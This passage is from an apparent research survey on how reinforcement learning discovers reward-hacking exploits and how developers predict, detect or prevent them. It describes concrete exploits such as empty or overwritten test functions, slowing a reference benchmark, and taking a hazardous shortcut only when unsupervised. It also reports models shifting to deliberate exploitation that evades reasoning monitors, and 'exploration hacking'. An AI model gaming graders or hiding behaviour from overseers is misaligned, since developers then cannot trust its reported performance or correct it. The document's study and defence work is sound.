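A simulator can beat real runs of the same recipe because five runs give only a rough estimate of the median when onset varies this much. The two zeros probably arise because most runs at the lower learning rate never reached the 50% threshold, and runs that never reach it are counted as reaching it at their last step. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

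SimHack is better suited to predicting how fast a known exploit spreads than to predicting whether training will discover an unknown one. It needs reference runs in which hacks occur and a detector that can label them. It also replaces any starting probability of zero with a small positive number, so the simulation begins from an assumed rate for a hack that never appeared in the 1,024 rollouts. All eight recipes in the table use the overwriting loophole, so they don't test whether dynamics learned from one loophole carry over to another.

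### Choosing an order that delays hacking

The ten reference runs used to fit the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three real runs of the 4B model, and each simulation adds almost no compute. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to compare hand-designed prompt orders and picked four that looked promising. They then trained real models with these four and with four ordinary orders: random, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first, and hack-prone problems last.

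On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later with the chosen orders, although the training problems were the same. Before onset, the models solved 4.7% more problems honestly, in relative terms. A developer who stops training when hacking takes over would therefore get nearly twice as much useful training from the same flawed environment. The gain over a random order may be smaller than 96.6%, because the comparison also includes the easy-first order, which tended to bring hacking forward. The exploit could still take over in a longer run, since a later onset doesn't mean the model has become resistant to it.

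The fitted values of b also suggest which problems spread hacking to others. The highest-ranked was a grid-colouring problem. One sampled answer to it listed the results for three grid sizes and returned 0 for everything else. These rankings are estimates from the fitted model. Removing the problem and training again would test its effect directly.

### Gridworlds where the policy settles too soon

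Too little exploration can keep a model from finding the intended behaviour as well as an exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games published in 2017, so that language models could play them as text. Some of the games have an observed reward, which the model trains on, and a hidden reward for what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the games.

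In one game, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but earns its observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step on and off a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models reached an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden reward near 0, compared with a maximum of about 50 for completing laps. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a short path through a hazardous square, which lowers its observed reward only when a supervisor is watching. The models learned to take the short path.

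Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure. They argue that the models are competent enough to find a nearby reward immediately, so they settle on it before trying anything better. The researchers tried several remedies:

- **A prompt encouraging exploration.** It asked the model to consider unexplored areas and to question the obvious move. In Absent Supervisor, this delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.
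- **A longer memory.** Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference.
- **More detailed credit.** Comparing individual actions, and not just whole games, led to the same behaviour.
- **An entropy bonus.** This rewards the policy for keeping its choice of tokens varied. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same strategies as before. With 0.1, their output became incoherent.

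Exploration is only part of the explanation, though, because in two of the games the observed reward gives the model little incentive to change. In Boat Race, an untrained comparison model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and averaged an observed reward of 24, barely above the 22 that the trained models got from stepping back and forth. Discovering laps would therefore have gained them little. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more observed reward when nobody is watching, so better exploration could teach a model to take the long path under supervision but not otherwise.

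A third game, Island Navigation, is a clearer case of failed discovery. The observed reward matches what the designer wants, and reaching the goal earns about 45 points. Models up to 7B instead learned to walk into the water, because this ended the game early and lost fewer points than wandering around, the main alternative they had sampled. One run of the 14B model found the goal, but other runs did not do so consistently. Following unfamiliar routes for many steps would have helped, but the entropy bonus encouraged the models to vary individual tokens and did not produce this kind of exploration.

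### Temperature, entropy and novelty bonuses

Temperature is the simplest exploration setting. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the next tokens, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes as broader but undirected exploration. Deng and colleagues kept the temperature at 0.7, so their runs don't show how it affects hacking.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses a reward for agreeing with the model's other answers. A policy can exploit this reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. In this analysis, temperature changes how fast the policy collapses onto a single answer but not whether it does. An entropy bonus can change the outcome, but over a certain range of bonus strengths, varied answers and a single repeated answer are both stable, so the result depends on the starting policy.

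*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training with a reward based on the entropy of the model's own tokens collapsed into short responses at all three temperatures tried, from 0.8 to 1.2. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse, and increasing the number of rollouts from 8 to 16 changed its form. These exploits are easy to find by chance, so neither work tests whether a higher temperature helps a policy find a rare one.

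Researchers have measured how reward hacking responds to the number of rollouts, prompt order, temperature, entropy bonuses and prompts that encourage exploration, but most of these have been tested in only one or two studies. Many other exploration methods are in use. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses for outcomes that have been rare in training, for responses that a second network scores as unfamiliar, and for answers that differ in meaning from the rest. There seem to be no published tests of how these bonuses affect reward hacking in language models.

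This gap is significant because such bonuses are meant to overcome the limit that keeps rare exploits from spreading. If an exploit is unusual enough to earn a novelty bonus, the policy may begin to learn it before the grader has rewarded it. Another method on the same list gives extra weight to correct answers that the policy considered unlikely. If the grader is flawed, those answers would include rare exploits.

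### Can training go beyond the starting model?

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more common, a developer who sampled the starting policy enough times could in principle find every exploit the model might learn. But if it can build new behaviour, some exploits will appear only during training. Researchers have debated which is true mostly using mathematics and programming problems with correct answers, not exploits.

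The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32B original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. They concluded that training had made good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. They also checked the reasoning behind the hardest solved problems by hand and found that most of the original models' successes were not lucky guesses.

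*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) examined which individual questions models gained or lost the ability to solve, with particular attention to ProRL, a method for very long training that periodically resets the reference model. ProRL's developers reported that it extended what a model could do. Across 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the original model never had, but lost 175 that the original could solve. On a few tasks, such as one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the first version of the ProRL model kept an advantage even at the largest number of attempts.

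By late 2026, most evidence from released models suggested that gains of this kind are small. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from. Newly solved problems, minus those lost, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. The rest of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and making fewer mistakes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the original model, given 64 attempts at each problem, could solve all 29 that a short training run had apparently fixed. It also concludes that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. An August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, reports that ProRL extended ability on some hard tasks but plateaued on others.

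### Learning from failures alone

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the sampling limit applies to honest solutions too. But in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that training can make progress even on problems with no correct rollout. When they updated a 7B model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, it solved a larger share of problems on difficult benchmarks within 256 attempts than the original model did.

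Standard GRPO would learn nothing from these groups. Chen and colleagues scored each failure −1 without subtracting the group's average, so the updates made the failed answers less likely and other answers more likely. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers to a problem are variations on one mistake, and training halves that share to 45%. If all other answers rise in proportion, each becomes 5.5 times as likely, including answers the policy has never sampled.

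By the same arithmetic, penalising repeated failures on a problem that a model can't solve would make every other output more likely, including exploits. On such a problem, the first exploit to earn a reward would have no honest solutions to compete with. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because they studied mathematics with reliable checking. The risk is a reason to examine such methods before using them with a weak grader.

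### Combining skills the model already has

A policy might also discover a new behaviour by combining familiar ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it had learned only separately. They also found that this ability carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that training can build new chains of reasoning by improving steps the model can already do.

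*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models learned to solve longer chains of problems if fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, but did not improve if they had seen only the individual parts.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a likely explanation. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models could do both almost perfectly. Qu then trained them with reinforcement learning on sequences of two to four operations, rewarding them only if the whole sequence was correct. Some copies had first been trained on 100 examples of combined operations.

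| Model | Success before and after reinforcement learning, separate operations only | The same, with 100 combined examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

Before training, Gemma already produced the combination on rare occasions. It appeared to have learned it from nothing because it had failed all 9,600 attempts at the held-out test problems. But Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. If it solved each of those six only once, its starting success rate was about one in 21,000. So in this experiment, knowing the parts was not enough for Gemma to learn the combination, but a very low rate of complete successes was.

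### What the dispute means for exploits

Both sides usually treat a problem as unsolvable for a model if the model fails in some fixed number of attempts. This standard works poorly for exploits. Qwen3-4B's test-overwriting exploit initially appeared in 0.09% of outputs. At that rate, 256 attempts at a prompt would miss it 79% of the time, so it would usually seem beyond the model's ability, even though training found it in every run.

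Unlike an honest solution, an exploit such as an empty `run_tests()` works on every problem. A policy may therefore need to sample it on only a few prompts before training makes it common on the rest. So even if training leads to few newly solved problems, that is weak evidence that it will rarely spread an exploit to prompts where the starting policy never used it.

If Yue and colleagues are right, heavy sampling before training should reveal most of the exploits a run could learn, provided the developer uses the training prompts and can recognise the exploits. Results from ProRL and from Chen and colleagues suggest this search could miss some exploits, particularly before a long run or one that penalises failures. A smaller search could easily mislead. In Qu's experiment, a developer who tested Gemma only on the held-out problems would have recorded no successes and expected no learning.

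Testing the parts of an exploit separately can overstate or understate a model's chance of performing the whole exploit. A model may be able to find a grader's file and to edit it, but never do both in one attempt. Other models in Qu's study had practised the second operation only inside longer sequences. They almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, but sometimes used it correctly in a complete solution. Reinforcement learning then made those solutions much more common.

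## Can developers predict or prevent the discovery of an exploit?

The simplest way to predict whether training will discover an exploit is to sample the starting policy on the training prompts and count how often the exploit appears. This works well for common exploits, but rare ones require far more samples. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of seeing a one-in-a-million exploit needs about three million rollouts, many times more than most of the experiments described so far used in training. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that take fewer rollouts to detect. They have also tried to find loopholes before the policy does, or to steer the policy away from them.

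### Estimating the rate of a rare exploit

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing samples from a different distribution, where the event is common, and correcting for the difference. EleutherAI tried this in its early-warning study, on the assumption that a reasoning model usually thinks about an exploit before writing it. The researchers supplied the opening words of such reasoning, let the model continue, and counted the exploits. They weighted each exploit by how likely the model was to write that opening unprompted:

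estimated rate = (1/m) Σ E(xᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

Here m is the number of attempts, and E(xᵢ) is 1 if attempt i ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model would write the opening yᵢ with probability p(yᵢ), and the source that supplied the opening writes it with probability q(yᵢ).

Suppose the source writes a cheating opening in one of every 10 attempts, while the model would write it in one of every 100,000. Suppose also that half the attempts that begin this way end in an exploit. In 1,000 attempts, the source would produce about 50 exploits, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the model's estimated exploit rate is one in 200,000. Sampling directly from the model would take about 200,000 attempts to find a single exploit.

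The openings must lead to exploits and be text the model might plausibly write. To get them, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then let the copy reason before it answered. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from this copy led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for openings by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The model, GPT-OSS 20B, was learning djinn exploits by supervised fine-tuning, with hints in the prompts. The researchers compared their estimates with the rates from direct sampling.

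| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 90 |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low through checkpoint 15. They were also very noisy, and the estimate at checkpoint 76 was an impossible 140%.

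### Early exploits looked accidental

The estimates were too low because the assumption behind them was mostly wrong early in training. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the directly sampled exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the reasoning for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and only about one in six by checkpoint 44. So most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to end in code the grader wrongly accepted, like the `check()` accident described at the start. Estimates based on openings about cheating miss these exploits. A word search is a crude test and the early samples are small, but the change over training is large.

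The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each type of exploit, the researchers used how fast the estimate rose over the first few checkpoints to predict whether the exploit would pass 10% of outputs. Over checkpoints up to about step 14, the estimates rose faster for all six exploit types that emerged than for any of the ten that did not. The log-probability of sample exploits, a simpler measure, did no better than guessing.

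This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model that never trained on exploits and only two from the exploit-trained model, so the method mainly had to tell the two models apart. Nobody has shown that the trend can separate exploits that emerge from those that don't within a single reinforcement learning run.

A rising estimate is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a low one is not reassuring. Direct sampling worked better for the first exploits, since about 10,000 attempts at checkpoint 1 found two. Importance sampling may be more useful for complicated exploits that a model is unlikely to write by accident. Four such types first appeared in direct samples at checkpoint 25, when their estimated rate of about one in 1,200 was close to the measured rate of about one in 1,000.

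### Asking the model about its grader

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for a warning sign in what the model learns about its grader. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with the same three loopholes that Golechha and colleagues used, but didn't describe the loopholes in the prompts. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it worked. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. Their score, PRIME, is the share of exploits for which all three ratings were at least 4.

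The model first got better at judging correctness (around step 27), then at predicting the grader (step 47), and then at explaining exploits (step 103). Sustained exploitation, defined as exploits in at least 25% of outputs at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164, about 40 steps after the PRIME score passed 0.35.

The score also added information that the current exploit rate did not provide. Among checkpoints where under 5% of outputs were exploits, the rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. The later rate was only 25% for low-scoring checkpoints where 15% to 30% of outputs were already exploits. Removing the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities reduced exploitation by 26 percentage points. This suggests that the abilities contribute to exploitation, although the removal also made ordinary failures more common.

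The 0.35 threshold was observed in these runs and has not been tested as an alarm level. A bigger limitation is that the developer needs examples of the exploit to show the model, so the method can't warn of an unknown one. It is best suited to flaws that a developer already knows about and has decided not to fix.

Beigi and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning about exploits changed during training. At step 40, 82% of this reasoning treated the exploits as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and 74% described the output as wrong. EleutherAI saw a similar change from accidental to deliberate exploitation with a different model and training method. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of cheating is therefore likely to miss the start of exploitation, when detection would be most useful.

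Fixing the grader late did not undo what the model had learned. When the researchers switched to a correct grader at about step 180, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the PRIME score barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed grader, and exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who patches a loophole mid-run should probably also return to an earlier checkpoint, because the current policy may quickly exploit any similar flaw that remains.

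### Testing the grader before training

Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to graders. Ray generated wrong answers of several known types and ran each through a deliberately flawed grader and a stricter one. An answer that only the flawed grader accepts is a candidate exploit.

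The flawed mathematics grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers (83%), mainly because it took the first number it found in the response. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Ray also tested math-verify, a widely available grader, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on how strict the task is meant to be. A stricter grader rejected these ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers, though it could read fewer formats.

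A clean report can also mislead. A tool that checks the format of structured data accepted none of 80 faulty inputs, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the test never reached the rules it was supposed to check.

The fuzzer measures how often a grader accepts an exploit but, as Ray notes, does not model what a trained policy would write. Acceptance is only one of the two components of exposure, which predicted the first exploit in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A developer therefore also needs samples from the starting policy to decide which flaws to fix first.

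The choice of which wrong answers to patch can matter a great deal. In their multiplication experiment, Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a wrong answer that the grader accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that each worked on only one problem. The model's accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first patch and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The grader's score was above 97% in every case, so developers could not have told from the reward curve which patch was better.

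### Why a searcher and a policy find different flaws

A language model can search more flexibly than a fuzzer. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models look for ways to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%) without seeing the graders' code. The researchers then built a loop in which one model attacks a grader, another patches it, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass.

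On KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast GPU programs, the loop reduced the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to 0%. It worked less well on the more varied tasks of Terminal Bench, where a stronger model that received no hints still succeeded in 17% of attacks, down from 39%.

A search for exploits can find flaws that a policy would probably miss. On one KernelBench task, the score was the speed of the submitted program relative to a reference program. An attacker that could read the grader's code found that it could slow down the reference, and reported a speedup of nearly 94,000 times. In 49 attempts without access to the code, the attacker never found this exploit. A policy that can't see the grader may be just as unlikely to find it. Some flaws also make little difference when left open during training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*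 (2026) cites an experiment in which training with leaky tests changed results on held-out problems by only 0.20 points.

A policy can also find flaws that a searcher misses. A searcher that is trying to cheat samples mostly deliberate exploits, whereas early exploits in training are often accidents. The searcher also makes far fewer attempts. Zhong and colleagues' attacker had at most three tries per round, while training may sample thousands of rollouts at every step. And each update changes the policy, so an exploit that neither the searcher nor the starting policy would write can become likely later.

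*Gaia2* (2026), which describes a set of tasks for AI agents, reports such a case. An agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which caused the language model judging them to accept wrong results. The developers normally test their grader by making small changes to correct answers, but these changes would be very unlikely to produce such code. They fixed the flaw by adding a check on style.

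*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used both kinds of search for a model with about a trillion parameters. Before training, a "hack agent" attacked the environments and found many exploits that the developers had not seen in earlier training. The developers patched these and repeated the search until the agent found no more. They still expected the policy to discover new shortcuts, so they kept checking rollouts during training and gave confirmed exploits zero reward.

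Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout, but each step had about 25,000 rollouts, so there could still have been up to about 500 per step. Although these received no reward, the figure excludes exploits that the checks missed, which training would reinforce.

### Training an attacker and a detector together

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for exploits. The attacker starts from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, so it is more likely to find the exploits the policy would find. It earns reward for scoring highly with a reward model while avoiding detection by an "Auditor", a small network that uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate whether a response is genuine.

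The researchers then train the real policy and multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate. Genuine high-scoring responses keep 78% to 82% of their reward on average, and exploits keep 5% to 7%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B also include a comparison with a KL penalty.

| | Before reinforcement learning | No defence | KL penalty | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
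| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Rate of gaming code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved on first try | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did better than the KL penalty on every measure, but the policy still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before training. The Auditor works mainly on exploits like those it has seen. One trained on sycophancy or overlong answers was barely better than chance at detecting code exploits. The Auditor's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, so it may miss unfamiliar exploits that the policy finds later. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals, so a grader that only runs tests would need a different detector.

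### What it costs to narrow exploration

A KL penalty discourages improvements as well as exploits. In the table above, it reduced sycophancy by 14 points but lowered helpfulness by 9. For coding, it removed about two-fifths of the model's gain in problems solved.

The penalty can even preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training without a penalty nearly eliminated wrong answers that each worked on only one problem. A strong penalty kept them at their starting rate, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

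Loosening the penalty over time recovers some of the loss, but the method matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares gradually weakening the penalty with periodically resetting the reference model, which should in theory lead to the same best policy. Weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, and resetting worked better still. The paper suggests this is because each reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has already proved accurate.

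More targeted methods reduce task performance less. Khalifa and colleagues kept the policy almost free of the exploit by cleaning the fine-tuning data, with no loss in task performance. Xiaomi instead added data by collecting cases in which its model had cheated and having the model revise the faulty reasoning and continue honestly. The developers report that training on these examples improved the model's behaviour, but give no figures. Deng and colleagues showed that choosing the order of prompts can also help, although this only delays the exploit.

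All of these methods except the KL penalty require someone to recognise the exploit first, which is the main argument for using the penalty despite its drawbacks.

### Prompts that permit the exploit

Developers can also accept that they won't prevent every exploit and try to limit what the model learns from the ones it finds. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grader is acceptable. This is meant to stop the model from generalising from exploiting graders to misbehaving elsewhere.

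In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the possible exploits in the prompt. Models that learned to exploit the tests also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague for misconduct. When the prompt also included a statement that hacking was acceptable, the models still exploited the tests, but their misbehaviour scores in other scenarios were close to those of models that had never learned to exploit the tests. An earlier Anthropic study had found the same. However, Golechha and colleagues found no benefit from such a statement in their replication, so the effect may depend on the model or the environment.

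The exploit may also continue to depend on the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence about passing the test to their training prompts, and two models exploited the check in nearly every attempt with the sentence but almost never without it.

Permitting an exploit in the prompt makes the model more willing to try it, so training may find it sooner. A policy that exploits nearly every task also learns little about doing the tasks as intended. Permission therefore makes most sense when training would probably find the exploit anyway. If the exploit is so rare that training would otherwise miss it, mentioning it in the prompt could lead the model to start using it.

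Teaching the same message in advance did not work. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But it learned to exploit the tests faster than before, and its wider misbehaviour got worse.

### Shaping why a model acts

Some researchers want to extend this idea by shaping which motives a model explores, as well as which actions. By motives they mean general features of a model that influence its behaviour across many situations. An accidental exploit and a deliberate one earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which motive training strengthens. A developer could therefore use prompts, or discard rollouts with suspicious reasoning, to favour the harmless motive without having to stop the policy from earning reward.

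This proposal is largely untested. The inoculation results are consistent with it, but no experiment has clearly separated the effect of motives from the effect of actions. A model might also learn to describe its motives differently while the causes of its behaviour stay the same. And a model that starts with an innocent motive may not keep it over a long run. The model that Beigi and colleagues studied first treated exploits as correct solutions and later submitted them knowing they were wrong, although the grader rewarded both alike.

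A capable model might also deliberately avoid trying behaviour that training would reward, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* studies. This makes the absence of an exploit during training weaker evidence of safety.
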